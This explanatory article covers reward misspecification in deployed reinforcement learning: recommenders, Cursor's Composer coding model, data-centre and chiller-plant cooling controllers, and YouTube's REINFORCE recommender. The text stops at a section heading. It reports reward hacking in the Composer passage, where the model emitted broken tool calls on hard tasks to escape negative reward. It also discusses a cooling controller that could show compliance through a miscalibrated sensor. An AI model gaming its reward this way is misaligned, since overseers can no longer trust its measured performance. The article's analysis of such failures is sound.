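# Where reward design goes wrong in deployed reinforcement learning systems

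## How rewards, proxies and feedback work

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to maximise the total. Outside games, robots and language models, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) lists field applications in recommendation, bidding, dispatch, stock control, pricing, video encoding, chip design and the control of buildings.

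The intended objective of a reinforcement learning system is what its designers want it to achieve, such as viewers who are glad they opened an app or a building that stays comfortable on less electricity. Designers can usually describe this objective in words, but training requires something a computer can log. They therefore reward a proxy, a measurable quantity that tends to move with the intended objective, such as watch time as a measure of enjoyment. Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the rule that assigns rewards and what the designers or the people affected want. It can lead to reward hacking, which is behaviour that increases the reward without improving results on the intended objective, or while making them worse.

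### States, actions and returns

*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) explains the parts of a reinforcement learning system with a hypothetical video app. A video starts when the user opens the app. The user can swipe it away, and if they watch to the end, another begins. The *state* is the information the system uses to choose, here the history of videos watched and skipped. The *action* is the choice of the next video. The *policy* is the rule for choosing an action given the state, and the *reward function* scores each step, for instance by the minutes watched.

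A designer could write the policy by hand, for example as a rule to show recent videos on the topic whose videos the user most often finishes. This soon bores people, and it never tests topics they have not yet seen. With reinforcement learning, the designer chooses only the reward and the general form of the policy, and the algorithm sets the policy's details by trial and error. The algorithm therefore has to explore, which means sometimes choosing a video other than its current best guess. The simplest way is to pick a video at random with some small probability.

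The reward can be a single measurement, a mixture of several, or the output of a reward model, a second model that engineers train on data about preferences or outcomes. Facebook's Horizon, a reinforcement learning platform that Rawat describes, stores a list of business metrics for every decision. It computes the reward only at training time, by multiplying each metric by a weight that the platform's user chooses.

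Training maximises the sum of rewards over time, and usually counts later rewards for less. The sum from time t onward is the discounted return:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + γ³rₜ₊₃ + …

Here r is the reward at each step and γ is the discount factor, which lies between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes two purposes for the discount factor. It keeps the sum finite when the interaction has no fixed end, and it makes early rewards count more than late ones. At γ = 0.99, for example, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts as 0.86. At γ = 0, the system is myopic, and only the next reward matters. As a rule of thumb, the horizon, or how far ahead consequences still count, is about 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is roughly ten steps at γ = 0.9 and a hundred at γ = 0.99.

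The choice of horizon changes behaviour even when the reward stays the same. Gilbert and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that brakes hard just before every stop sign because its horizon is too short. If the horizon is too long, the car might drive well below the speed limit to save fuel or to prepare for congested junctions miles ahead.

### Prediction, bandits and logged data

A supervised model learns from labelled examples to predict a quantity, such as how long a person will watch a video given its length, content and popularity. Engineers judge the model by its accuracy, and somebody still has to decide how to use the prediction. A reinforcement learning system instead tries to maximise watch time, and its own choices determine which data it receives next.

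A contextual bandit lies between the two. It observes a situation, picks an action and collects a reward, but it treats the next situation as independent of that action. In Murphy's example of online advertising, the context is the page a reader has open, the action is the advertisement shown, and the reward is a click. The bandit must still explore to find out which advertisements work, but it does not plan for how an advertisement will affect the reader later.

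Which description fits a given product is partly an empirical question, and Horizon includes a check that fits a model to the logged data to help answer it. If nothing in the state helps to predict the next state, the problem isn't sequential and an ordinary predictive score is enough. If no feature of the state both responds to the action and predicts reward, a bandit is enough. Facebook used Horizon to decide whether to send or drop notifications, and Rawat reports that the argument for full reinforcement learning was that a notification's value can arrive long after the decision to send it.

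A policy can learn from live users or from a fixed set of past data. The second approach is called offline reinforcement learning, and Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define its goal as finding near-optimal policies in data already collected. The difficulty is that an older policy produced that data. Suppose the older policy showed a cookery clip one time in ten, and a candidate policy would show it five times in ten in the same situation. To estimate the candidate's reward, engineers can give each logged showing five times the weight. They need to know the probability the old policy gave to each action, which is why Horizon logs it at the moment of decision. If the old policy never showed the clip, engineers can't use reweighting to estimate how the clip would have done.

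In online learning, a system updates its policy based on how users respond to it. The software company Cursor does this with its coding model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes turning users' responses into rewards and releasing a new version as often as every five hours. Many systems combine online and offline learning. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) describes a cycle of online learning during a deployment, offline analysis afterward, and redeployment.

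Gilbert and colleagues suggest that a policy trained offline is less prone to reward hacking because it cannot explore. That seems right for exploits that a system can find only by exploring. Offline training does not help, however, if the log records watch time but not whether viewers enjoyed what they watched.

### A video app with two policies

The following example uses invented numbers. The video app's engineers have two candidate policies. The variety policy mixes subjects and lets users stop for the evening. The cliffhanger policy favours serials whose episodes end in suspense. The company compares them in an A/B test, a live experiment that randomly assigns each user to one of the policies. It also asks users whether their time was well spent, but the reward does not include their answers.

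| | Variety policy | Cliffhanger policy |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes watched per user per day | 30 | 42 |
| Users who call the time well spent | 80% | 55% |
| Chance that a user is still using the app the next day | 99% | 97% |

If the reward counts only the minutes watched today, the cliffhanger policy scores 12 minutes higher. The logs are accurate, and the algorithm is working correctly when it selects that policy.

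One repair is to add the survey result to the reward, for example as minutes of viewing plus a weight w times the share of satisfied users. The variety policy then scores 30 + 0.80w and the cliffhanger policy 42 + 0.55w. The variety policy scores higher only if w is above 48, which means the company values turning one dissatisfied user into a satisfied one at more than 48 minutes of viewing. Viewing data cannot determine w, because choosing it requires a judgement about what the app is for.

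Another fix is to lengthen the horizon without changing the reward. If each step is one day, and a user watches m minutes a day and stays from one day to the next with probability q, the expected discounted return is m/(1 − γq). At γ = 0.9, the cliffhanger policy still leads, by 331 to 275. At γ = 0.99, it loses, 1,058 to 1,508, because the longer horizon counts more of the viewing lost when users leave. The ranking changes at a γ of about 0.96, which corresponds to a horizon of about 26 days.

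The longer horizon works here only because dissatisfied users eventually spend fewer minutes on the service. If habit or friends kept people coming back, so that the chance of return was 99% under both policies, the cliffhanger policy would earn more total reward at every discount factor, even though its users would still regret their evenings.

### Three routes to an unintended objective

The app's reward omits satisfaction, so nothing in training preserves it where it conflicts with minutes. Omissions can be crude, as in Gilbert and colleagues' maze example, where the reward measures only the distance to the goal and the agent learns to go around the maze instead of through it. They can also be hard to notice in a reward that looks complete. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites a taxonomy by Pan and colleagues that separates wrong weights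 from errors of ontology (a poor stand-in for the right concept) and of scope (a measurement over too narrow a domain).

A learner can also exploit a flaw in how the reward is recorded. Cursor's coding model, Composer, has to call tools to read files or run commands. Cursor's engineers at first discarded any training example with an invalid tool call, presumably to clean the data. As a result, a broken call on a hard task avoided the negative reward that a valid attempt could receive. Composer began producing broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Jackson and colleagues report that they fixed this by keeping the broken calls and counting them as negative examples.

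*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes reward hacking as a policy exploiting "omissions or artifacts" in a measured objective, which covers both the maze and the broken calls. This definition fits less well when the system changes the people or the market it learns from. Deploying the system may itself turn a fair proxy into a bad one within a year. Gilbert and colleagues give the example of a well-known face in a video's thumbnail, which at first predicts clicks well. Once a recommender acts on that prediction, makers of poor videos put famous faces on their thumbnails too, and the link between faces and clicks weakens.

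A system can also change what its users want through what it shows them, which is called an induced preference shift. Suppose that after a year of cliffhangers, 80% of the app's remaining users call their time well spent, up from 55%. Users may have come to like serials because of the policy, or those who disliked serials may have left. The survey average alone does not show which happened, and even if the designers knew, they would still have to decide whether the old tastes or the new ones should count.

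These routes often occur together, and each needs a different remedy. Better data handling fixed the broken tool calls but would not help with the missing satisfaction score. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) describes a formal test, from Skalse and colleagues, of whether a proxy is safe to optimise. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the true expected return. Watch time in the invented app clearly fails this test.

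### Control, behavioural and exogenous feedback

The changing market is one example of feedback. Gilbert and colleagues distinguish three kinds of feedback in a white paper that also sorts design risks into four types and proposes a form of documentation called Reward Reports. Their simplest example is a thermostat.

An ordinary thermostat reads the temperature and switches the furnace on or off. The furnace changes the temperature, which changes the next reading. In *control feedback* like this, actions respond to observations under a fixed rule. An engineer chose that rule, so the thermostat is not doing reinforcement learning.

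A smart thermostat also revises its rule for how readily to fire the furnace, based on how well it has kept the room at the target temperature. It might, for example, heat more aggressively in winter. This trial-and-error learning, called *behavioural feedback*, distinguishes reinforcement learning from classical control. The current rule determines which data the thermostat collects, and the thermostat then uses those data to update the rule.

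*Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems* (Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues, 2022) extends the thermostat example to a household that adapts to the system, in which the occupants dress differently and other appliances may draw more power because the rooms are warmer. Both changes can affect the temperature that the thermostat measures, and the reward function has no term for the costs of either. This is *exogenous feedback*, in which the world outside the designers' model changes in response to the system.

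All three kinds of feedback are harder to see in a recommender. Control feedback means choosing the next video based on what the user has just watched or skipped. Behavioural feedback means revising the policy after many such choices. This revision can make it unclear who is responsible for the results. Gilbert and colleagues ask who is responsible for what a person sees after they watch violent extremist videos and the system learns to offer them more. Exogenous feedback affects the people who make the material. A news recommender that maximises clicks may lead editors to write clickbait headlines, even though its designers treated the supply of articles as fixed.

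The line between control and exogenous feedback depends on what the designer includes in the state and how long the horizon is. A contextual bandit ignores the effect of its actions on later situations, so its model leaves out any drift in users' tastes. It cannot plan to change those tastes, which is a real safeguard, but it may still change them without accounting for the change. If the system has a long horizon and a state that reveals taste, its model can capture the drift, and the policy can earn reward by steering users' tastes.

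A system can have these feedback loops without reinforcement learning. A supervised model that engineers keep retraining on fresh data also learns from data that its earlier outputs helped to shape. In 2022 Gilbert and colleagues wrote that the large social media sites still relied mostly on supervised models, although Google was working towards reinforcement learning for its recommendations. A harmful feed is therefore not proof that reinforcement learning produced it.

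### Grades of evidence

Claims that a reward went wrong rest on three grades of evidence, and they support different conclusions.

Operators *observed some failures in live systems*, including the broken tool calls. An operator knows the reward function, holds the logs and can run an A/B test, so it can trace a behaviour to its cause. Outsiders usually cannot check the operator's account, and the operator decides which accounts to publish.

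*Outsiders measured* other effects, including academics, journalists and regulators who study what a platform shows people and what happens to them afterwards. They have less reason to make the product look good, but they seldom see the reward, so they have trouble identifying causes. Gilbert and colleagues ask, for example, whether political instability comes from the mere presence of conspiracy videos on Facebook or from the company's decision to optimise an undesirable metric. An outside measurement can establish that something happened without showing which of these caused it.

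The remaining failures have been *shown only in simulation*. Simulation is the best place to demonstrate a mechanism because the experimenter can see everything and change one thing at a time. Whether the mechanism operates in a real product depends on how closely the simulation resembles the real world, and people are hard to simulate accurately. Jackson and colleagues say that the computer their coding model works on is much easier to simulate than the person using the model. If a simulated viewer's tastes change easily, a recommender trained on that viewer will learn to change them.

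It is often unclear from company material whether the system used reinforcement learning at all. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) faces the same problem with software agents. It treats blogs and documentation as evidence of how a product is deployed and at what scale, and separates this from reproducible evidence about the training method.

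Even successful deployments are rarely documented in public. Rawat finds field applications rare in the areas he covers, and few of them adequately documented. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) finds very few studies of real deployment. Accounts of failures are even rarer, and the reasons are mostly inferred, since a company that keeps quiet about a failure rarely explains why. A full account would reveal the reward function to competitors and to anyone who wants to game it, and admitting harm could lead to a lawsuit. More mundane reasons probably matter as much. A policy that does badly in an A/B test never launches, and engineers see it as another losing variant that nobody has time to write up.

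Cursor's post is an exception, but it reports failures that the company had already caught and fixed, in an article presenting the training method as a success. Published cases probably lean towards failures of that kind. They also lean towards failures that an operator can notice. When the proxy omits something that matters, the company's metric still goes up, and the operator may not know there is a failure to report unless somebody measures the missing thing separately.

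## Cooling plants from 2016 and the constraints around their reward

Designing a reward is easier for a cooling plant than for a video app, because the plant's owner wants to use less electricity and a meter records how much the plant uses. The owner also wants servers that don't overheat, rooms that people can work in and machines that last, which the meter doesn't measure. Engineers who put learned controllers into cooling plants mostly left these aims out of the reward and treated them as constraints, which are limits the policy must respect no matter how much energy breaking them would save.

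### Google's data centres, 2016 and 2018

Google's AI laboratory DeepMind first built a system to advise plant operators. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes neural networks that learned from sensor logs to predict a data centre's power usage effectiveness (PUE), the energy use of the whole building divided by that of its computing equipment. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommendation would keep the data centre within operating limits. Evans and Gao report that the recommendations cut cooling energy by 40% in a live data centre. According to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), critics later faulted the claim for its lack of peer review and reproducibility.

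PUE is also a slightly odd thing to minimise, because a controller that can affect both parts of a ratio can improve the ratio while wasting energy. Suppose the computing equipment uses 100 units of energy and everything else uses 12, which gives a PUE of 1.12. If the room gets warmer and the fans inside the servers speed up, the equipment might use 103 units and the rest 10. PUE falls to about 1.10, while total energy rises from 112 to 113. These numbers are invented, and Evans and Gao report no such effect.

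*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the next version, which controlled the equipment directly. Every five minutes, neural networks predicted how possible actions would affect energy use. The system discarded actions with low-confidence predictions, then chose the action with the lowest predicted energy use among those that met the safety constraints. The data centre's local control system checked that action against its own limits before carrying it out. Operators could switch back to conventional rules at any time. Gamble and Gao also confined the system to a narrow operating range, giving up some savings for reliability.

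At launch, cooling efficiency was 12% better than its historical level, and nine months later it was about 30% better. A comparison with a historical baseline is weaker evidence than an A/B test, because the weather, load and equipment may have changed.

Neither of these posts uses the term reinforcement learning. In his 2026 survey, Rawat does not count Google's data-centre cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning unless a public primary source shows that the controller was a reinforcement learner rather than a form of predictive control. In model predictive control, the controller uses a model of the plant to plan a short series of actions, carries out the first, and plans again from fresh measurements. The systems described in the two posts fit that definition about as well as they fit reinforcement learning.

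A Google conference paper makes it harder to say whether such cooling systems count as reinforcement learning. Despite its title, *Data Center Cooling using Model-predictive Control* (Lu, Ryu and colleagues, 2018) describes the work on one server floor as reinforcement learning "in the wild". According to *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019), the controller learned a linear model of the data centre through random but safe exploration, then optimised its actions against that model at every step. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) calls the boundary between the two approaches blurry, since both plan with a model of the system and many versions of both learn that model from data.

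Rawat does accept a later DeepMind controller for commercial buildings as reinforcement learning, though its developers describe the core algorithm as similar to the one in Google's data centres. His distinction therefore seems to depend more on documentation than on the algorithm. It matters for counting deployments but much less for reward design, because a controller that minimises predicted energy use within limits can go wrong in the same ways whether or not we call it reinforcement learning.

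### The controller at two Trane sites

The later controller is much better documented in public. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes tests carried out with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building management systems. The two test sites were a university plant that cooled several campus buildings and a building with a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic. At both, the controller ran the chiller plant, which produces cold water to cool the air indoors. Trane's existing controller followed hand-written rules about which machines to run and at what settings. The learned controller recommended those settings instead and left the low-level control loops in place.

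The reward for each five-minute step is the negative of the energy the chiller plant used. Each action has 12 dimensions, including water temperatures, pump flow and the numbers of chillers, pumps and cooling towers to run. Luo and colleagues worked with Trane and the facility managers to write 59 constraints on actions and 24 on observations. An action constraint might cap a chiller's temperature setting, and the software can guarantee that the cap is met by never proposing a higher setting. An observation constraint limits a future sensor reading, such as the temperature of the water leaving the plant, so the controller has to predict whether an action will break the limit.

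An ensemble of ten neural networks makes the predictions. All ten have the same structure, but they start from different random weights and receive the training data in a different order. From 50 measurements and the 12 action settings, each network predicts energy use and the 24 constrained readings over the next 15 minutes. Disagreement among the ten serves as a measure of uncertainty. At every step, the controller does the following:

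1. It generates up to about 100,000 candidate actions that satisfy the action constraints.
2. It removes any candidate whose predicted readings would cross a limit, after adding a safety margin of one standard deviation of the ensemble's predictions.
3. It usually picks the remaining candidate with the lowest predicted energy, again with a margin for uncertainty.
4. In 5% of steps it explores, favouring candidates that look promising but uncertain.

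If no candidate passes the second step, the system returns control to Trane's rules. The networks retrain daily on the data collected so far, so the results of yesterday's actions affect today's choices.

A horizon of 15 minutes covers only three steps. That is long enough for controlling water flow, which responds within about five minutes, but too short for deciding when to start and stop chillers, because one constraint stops them from cycling more than once every two hours. Instead of lengthening the horizon, Luo and colleagues set the number of chillers with hand-written rules, based on expert advice and past data. They also kept the order in which the chillers take turns out of the learner's control, since its effects run over weeks.

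Because the reward covers the whole plant, the controller could use more power in the cooling towers to save more in the chillers, and it often did so by making the tower water colder than Trane's rules did. But the reward doesn't count the fans that move air around the building, so a controller could in principle save energy at the plant by sending out warmer water, which would make those fans work harder. A limit on the water temperature restricts this.

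### What the two trials measured

Luo and colleagues ran a three-month A/B test at each site, alternating daily between the learned controller and Trane's rules. They dropped the two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and building load. The learned controller used 9% less energy in one test and 13% less in the other. Rawat assigns the lower figure to the campus, based on the order in which the paper introduces the sites.

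Daily alternation makes this much stronger evidence than Google's historical comparison. But it only supports a claim about the whole package, because Luo and colleagues report no ablations, which are tests that remove one component at a time. The trials were too short for each variant to run through the same range of weather. The package included the hand-written rules for how many chillers to run, which has a large effect on energy use, so some of the 9% and 13% savings may have come from those rules rather than learning.

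In the one trial where the paper plots savings over time, they also grew. Luo and colleagues suggest that more data, software fixes and autumn weather could each explain this, and the trial's design cannot separate their effects. Both trials took place between the warm and cool seasons, and savings were smaller in hot hours with heavy loads, so a full year in a hot climate might produce smaller savings. But engineers had tuned Trane's rules before the trials, so an ordinary plant might save more.

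The claim that occupants were just as comfortable is based on the fact that the learned controller stayed within the managers' limits about as often as Trane's rules did. Those limits are a proxy for comfort, since somebody in a badly ventilated corner could be uncomfortable while every sensor stayed in range.

### Why a constraint and a penalty lead to different choices

Luo and colleagues found it very hard to get anyone to give specific penalty values for breaches of the observation constraints. Small breaches were tolerable, which seems to call for subtracting a penalty from the reward for each degree over the limit. A facility manager can recognise an unacceptable situation, but an engineer can't work out from that how many kilowatt-hours a degree is worth. The team also couldn't guarantee that the plant would stay within its limits, because the limits apply to future readings that depend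 partly on the weather. As a compromise, they filtered on predictions, which keeps the plant within its limits as long as the predictions are right.

An invented example shows the difference. The water leaving the plant should stay at or below 45°F, and the controller can choose among three actions. Energy use is in kilowatt-hours over the next 15 minutes.

| Action | Predicted water temperature | Energy on a mild day | Energy on a hot day |
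|---|---|---|---|
| Cold water | 44.0°F | 50 | 100 |
| Just under the limit | 44.8°F | 46 | 92 |
| Warm water | 47.0°F | 40 | 80 |

Suppose the penalty is 5 kWh per degree over the limit, which adds 10 kWh to the total for warm water. On the mild day, energy use plus penalty comes to 50, 46 and 50 kWh for the three actions, so the controller stays just under the limit. On the hot day the totals are 100, 92 and 90 kWh, so it chooses warm water. The penalty is the same on both days, but exceeding the limit saves 12 kWh of energy on the hot day, compared with 6 on the mild day.

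A constraint removes the warm-water action before the controller compares energy, so the choice is the same on both days. A penalty would have to exceed 6 kWh per degree to produce that choice on the hot day, and more on a hotter one. Engineers could set the penalty at 1,000 and get nearly the same behaviour, but it would no longer reflect how much energy a degree is worth to anyone.

The filter also has drawbacks. If the standard deviation of the predicted temperature is 0.3°F, the filter treats the middle action as 45.1°F, which is over the 45°F limit, so the controller chooses cold water and uses an extra 4 or 8 kWh. If every action were predicted to exceed 45°F, the filter would reject them all, whereas a penalty would still let the controller choose the least bad one.

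Other data-centre research also supports intervening directly in a system's actions over adjusting its reward. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, describes a method that first imitates an existing controller and then corrects unsafe actions the policy proposes. It led to far fewer temperature violations than reward shaping, which adds terms to the reward to discourage them. The imitation stage may account for part of that difference.

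The same review describes a method that checks temperature limits for each rack, whereas earlier work assumed a uniform temperature. The average temperature can stay within its limit while one rack overheats, so designers need to choose what a constraint measures as carefully as what a reward measures.

### Faults in the predictions, the limits and the sensors

Most of the problems that Luo and colleagues describe in the Trane trials were in the constraints and in the predictions used to choose actions based on the reward. The reward itself did not need to be changed.

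The most serious fault was that the networks' predictions did not depend on the actions. The historical data came from Trane's fixed rules, under which many settings hardly varied. A network could predict energy use quite well from the weather and the load alone, so its average error looked good. But the controller chooses actions by comparing their predicted results, so a network that makes the same prediction for one chiller and for two is useless to it.

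Luo and colleagues detected this with unit tests on the model, named after the automated checks that programmers run on parts of a program. Each test takes a real data point, changes one action setting, and compares the change in the prediction with the change that engineers expect. At a load of about 200 tons of cooling (a ton is roughly 3.5 kilowatts), running two chillers uses more energy than running one, but at 800 tons it uses less. A test at low load would switch the input from two chillers to one and check that the predicted energy use falls. In early versions of the model, the prediction did not change at all when the input was switched.

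The team built a few dozen of these relationships from expert knowledge and historical data. For each one, they averaged the gap between the predicted and expected changes and divided it by a typical size for that relationship. They then averaged the results into one score, which became the main criterion for deploying a new model.

To make the networks capture the effects of actions, the team cut the measurements from 176 to 50 and gave separate parts of each network only the inputs relevant to their predictions. The team accepted that these changes sometimes made ordinary prediction error worse.

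The model still failed to learn some relationships, including the effect of the number of condenser water pumps, which use a lot of power. The team then trained it only on data collected while the learned controller was running, although Trane's rules had produced about ten times as much data. The smaller set contained deliberate variation, which probably made it possible to separate the effect of the pumps from the effects of everything that usually changed with them.

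These unit tests can only check what someone thought to test. Their expected values also came partly from the same historical logs that had caused the networks' errors, so the tests are most reliable where those logs contain real variation. Even so, they address a gap that *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* finds across the field, where researchers rarely connect prediction accuracy to the energy a plant actually saves.

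The constraints were also hard to specify, because facility managers had never had to write down everything they would object to and some of their rules were intricate. One temperature limit was calculated from several nested minimums and maximums of sensor readings and the managers' own settings. In some control steps, the limits conflicted, so no action satisfied them all. The fallback kept the plant running while engineers traced the conflict and revised the limits with Trane.

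Other limits left the learned controller some choice but were too strict. The engineers found these by comparing its decisions with those of Trane's rules, which sometimes took actions that the learned controller would have chosen but was not allowed to. A few limits were so tight that both controllers broke them. If a trusted controller regularly breaks a limit and nobody complains, the limit is probably wrong, though Trane's rules may instead have been breaking a sound limit. Luo and colleagues settled such cases by discussing them with Trane's experts, and describe the process as slow but necessary.

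Sensors remained a problem. Some stuck at one value, jumped suddenly or gave physically implausible readings, and some used different units from the constants in the constraints. Others drifted slowly until a technician recalibrated them, which changed the readings abruptly. The team repaired or dropped bad training data, added automatic checks to the live system, and used what they learned at the first site to write a checklist for the second.

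In one case, the learned controller worked around a faulty sensor calibration by itself. A limit of 45°F applied to the sensor on the main supply pipe, and a chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the main one. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47°F so that the main sensor read 45°F. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, which it is if the main sensor was right. If the main sensor read 2°F too low, the same setting would have sent out water above the limit while the logs showed full compliance. The controller would have chosen 47°F either way, because it had learned to keep the main sensor's reading within the limit.

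### Later results from data centres, homes and power systems

The Trane team had no accurate simulator of its plants, but Meta had one of its data centres. *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a policy trained in Meta's simulator. Training there could cover settings missing from the historical data, which avoids the problem of logs that hardly vary. In a pilot that began in 2021, the policy controlled only the amount of air supplied to the servers. On average, it cut supply fan energy use by 20% and water use by 4%, and Meta says that temperatures stayed within specification.

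These are the company's own figures, and its post describes no A/B test. Meta (2022) compared the simulator with 24 random dates in 2021 and found a mean error of 1.3°F in the temperature of the supplied air. That is small relative to the permitted range of 65°F to 85°F, but a mean error doesn't show whether the temperature stays within those limits in the worst hours.

Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that policies trained in simulation are hardly deployable in real data centres, and instead trained theirs directly on a data centre's operating logs. Meta's pilot is evidence against a strong version of that claim, at least for a company that knows its buildings in detail and uses the policy to control only the airflow. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* reports savings of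 14–21% from Zhan and colleagues' system in a production data centre.

The clearest evidence about comfort comes from one occupied house in Indiana, where Mulayim and colleagues ran a reinforcement learning controller and a predictive controller for one month each. Compared with a constant temperature setting, the reinforcement learning controller cut the heat pump's energy use by 20.9% (95% confidence interval 2.6–38.3%) and the predictive controller cut it by 18.1% (4.4–30.9%). The intervals overlap too much to tell which controller saved more.

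The learned controller kept the house cooler, and the occupants reported discomfort three times, once soon after it started and twice midway through the month. Predictive control kept them acceptably comfortable. The learned controller's objective combined deviation from the desired temperature with total and peak energy use, so energy savings could offset the penalty for a cold room. Mulayim and colleagues point to difficulties in starting the controller safely and to mismatches between its model and the real house. The cooler rooms presumably account for some of the energy saved.

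Before this study, published field tests of reinforcement learning in homes totaled only 43 days. Researchers have run more trials in commercial buildings, and Mulayim and colleagues describe one that compared several advanced controllers in a commercial testbed. A form of predictive control saved over 50% of energy there, and reinforcement learning saved 48%. Failures often came from communication errors between software systems rather than from the control algorithms.

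Small trials may also overstate savings. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (2026) argues this about tests of heating and cooling control in part of a building. The concern applies to earlier reinforcement learning trials in a single office room or on one floor, but less to the Trane tests, where the controller ran the whole chiller plant.

Results from cooling transfer only partly to other infrastructure. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) cites work on using offline reinforcement learning to control combustion in thermal power plants, and a study of how vulnerable learned controllers are when they reconfigure a power grid. A building can usually tolerate being too warm for an hour while its old controller takes over, but a grid or water network may not be able to switch back so easily. Its operators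 may also have legal duties for critical infrastructure.

Luo and colleagues, Gamble and Gao, and Meta do not report any controller that exploited its reward. This may be partly because the controllers could not easily distort an energy meter's readings with the settings they could change. However, all three accounts come from the companies that built the systems, and a constraint breach hidden by a faulty sensor would have looked to them like an energy saving.

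## Recommenders trained for engagement, 2018–2021

Video sites and social networks cannot directly measure whether people are glad they visited, so they have mostly rewarded engagement, meaning recorded activity such as clicks, watch time and comments. For years, their software predicted how a user would respond to each item and showed the items with the highest scores.

Clicks were a poor target. The New York Times' *The Making of a YouTube Radical* (2019) recounts how video makers inflated their view counts with exaggerated titles and salacious thumbnails. In March 2012, YouTube responded by giving more weight to watch time. Within weeks, views fell and watch time rose. Watch time was also a proxy, and the software still evaluated each video by the response it was likely to get.

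In 2015 a team from Google Brain, an AI research group at YouTube's parent company, began rebuilding the recommender around neural networks. Current and former employees told the newspaper that the new system tended to keep people in narrow niches until they got bored. A model that predicts one response at a time can easily fail to account for this boredom, because the tenth video about the same game may be the one a user is most likely to click tonight, even if it makes them less likely to return tomorrow.

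Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, call predicting only immediate engagement myopic. They argue that a recommender which models later behaviour can give up some engagement now to probe a user's interests or improve satisfaction. YouTube and Facebook both tried this approach between 2018 and 2021, keeping engagement as the reward but counting it further into the future.

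### YouTube's REINFORCE recommender

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2019) describes a reinforcement learner that YouTube used in its live service. It was one of many candidate generators, programs that each pick a small set of videos from a catalogue of millions. A separate ranking model scored the candidates before any of them appeared on the home page or in the panel beside a playing video.

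The learner's state is a list of numbers summarising a user's interests, which a neural network updates as the user watches. The policy gives every video a probability based on that state. The reward reflects several kinds of user activity, and a recommended video earns zero if the user does not click it. Each recommendation also gets credit for rewards over the next 4 to 10 hours, which is long enough to cover an evening's viewing but too short to capture whether the user regrets the habit a month later.

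REINFORCE, a general algorithm from 1992, adjusts the policy to make each recorded choice more likely, in proportion to the reward that followed. This was a problem at YouTube, where other recommenders, including older versions of the one being trained, had made most of the recorded choices. A video could collect a lot of reward simply because those systems had shown it often.

The remedy is the reweighting that engineers use to evaluate a policy on old logs. The size of each update becomes proportional to

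(π(a|s) / β(a|s)) × R

where π is the probability that the new policy gives to video a in state s, β is the probability that the older systems gave it, and R is the reward over the following hours. Chen and colleagues could not log β directly, because they did not control many of the other systems. They trained a second output of their network to estimate it.

The paper simulates training with and without this correction on ten items, numbered by their rewards from 1 to 10. The old policy favours the worst items, showing item 1 in 18% of cases and item 10 in 2%. Without the correction, the new policy settles on probabilities proportional to reward times past exposure, so it chooses items 5 and 6 about 14% of the time each and item 10 less than 5% of the time, the same as item 1. With the correction, the policy learns to choose item 10 every time.

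An exact correction would also multiply in the ratios for every later choice in the session, but that product can become enormous. Chen and colleagues used only the ratio for the current choice, accepting a small bias, and capped it at about 20. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) develops a version that multiplies the ratios over several steps.

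YouTube also shows many videos at once. The ordinary correction teaches the policy to put nearly all its probability on the single best video, which does little to fill the rest of the page. Chen and colleagues therefore trained the policy on the chance that a video appears at least once in K independent draws, which is 1 − (1 − π)ᴷ. This multiplies each update by a further factor:

K(1 − π)ᴷ⁻¹

At K = 16, the update for a video with almost no probability is multiplied by about 16. A video with a 10% chance in each draw appears in 81% of sets, and its multiplier is about 3.3. At 20%, it appears in 97% of sets and the multiplier falls to about 0.6, so training mostly stops promoting it and other videos can gain probability. The derivation assumes that a user interacts with at most one video in the set.

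The team tested these changes on live users in a series of A/B tests.

| Change | Time spent watching | Number of videos viewed |
|---|---|---|
| Train on data that includes some random exploration | +0.07% | Not reported |
| Add the ordinary correction | No significant change | +0.53% |
| Replace it with the top-K correction, K = 16 | +0.85% | −0.16% |
| Raise the cap on the ratio from about 20 to about 148 | −0.52% | Not reported |

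Each test used the production system of its time as the control, so the gains cannot be added up to give a total for reinforcement learning. The loss from the higher cap is still relevant to reward design. Chen and colleagues explain that a policy with a loose cap could overfit to a few logged choices that happened to earn a high reward. Both versions used the same reward function, but the one with the looser cap probably learned more from these chance rewards.

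The paper's stated aim is users' long-term satisfaction, but its reported results are counts of activity. Chen and colleagues took it as a sign of greater enjoyment when people watched more videos without spending more time, and as a better experience of the whole page when people spent more time on slightly fewer videos. Either interpretation could be right, but if more videos and fewer videos can both count as improvement, neither figure is much of a test of satisfaction.

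### SlateQ and the value of a whole page

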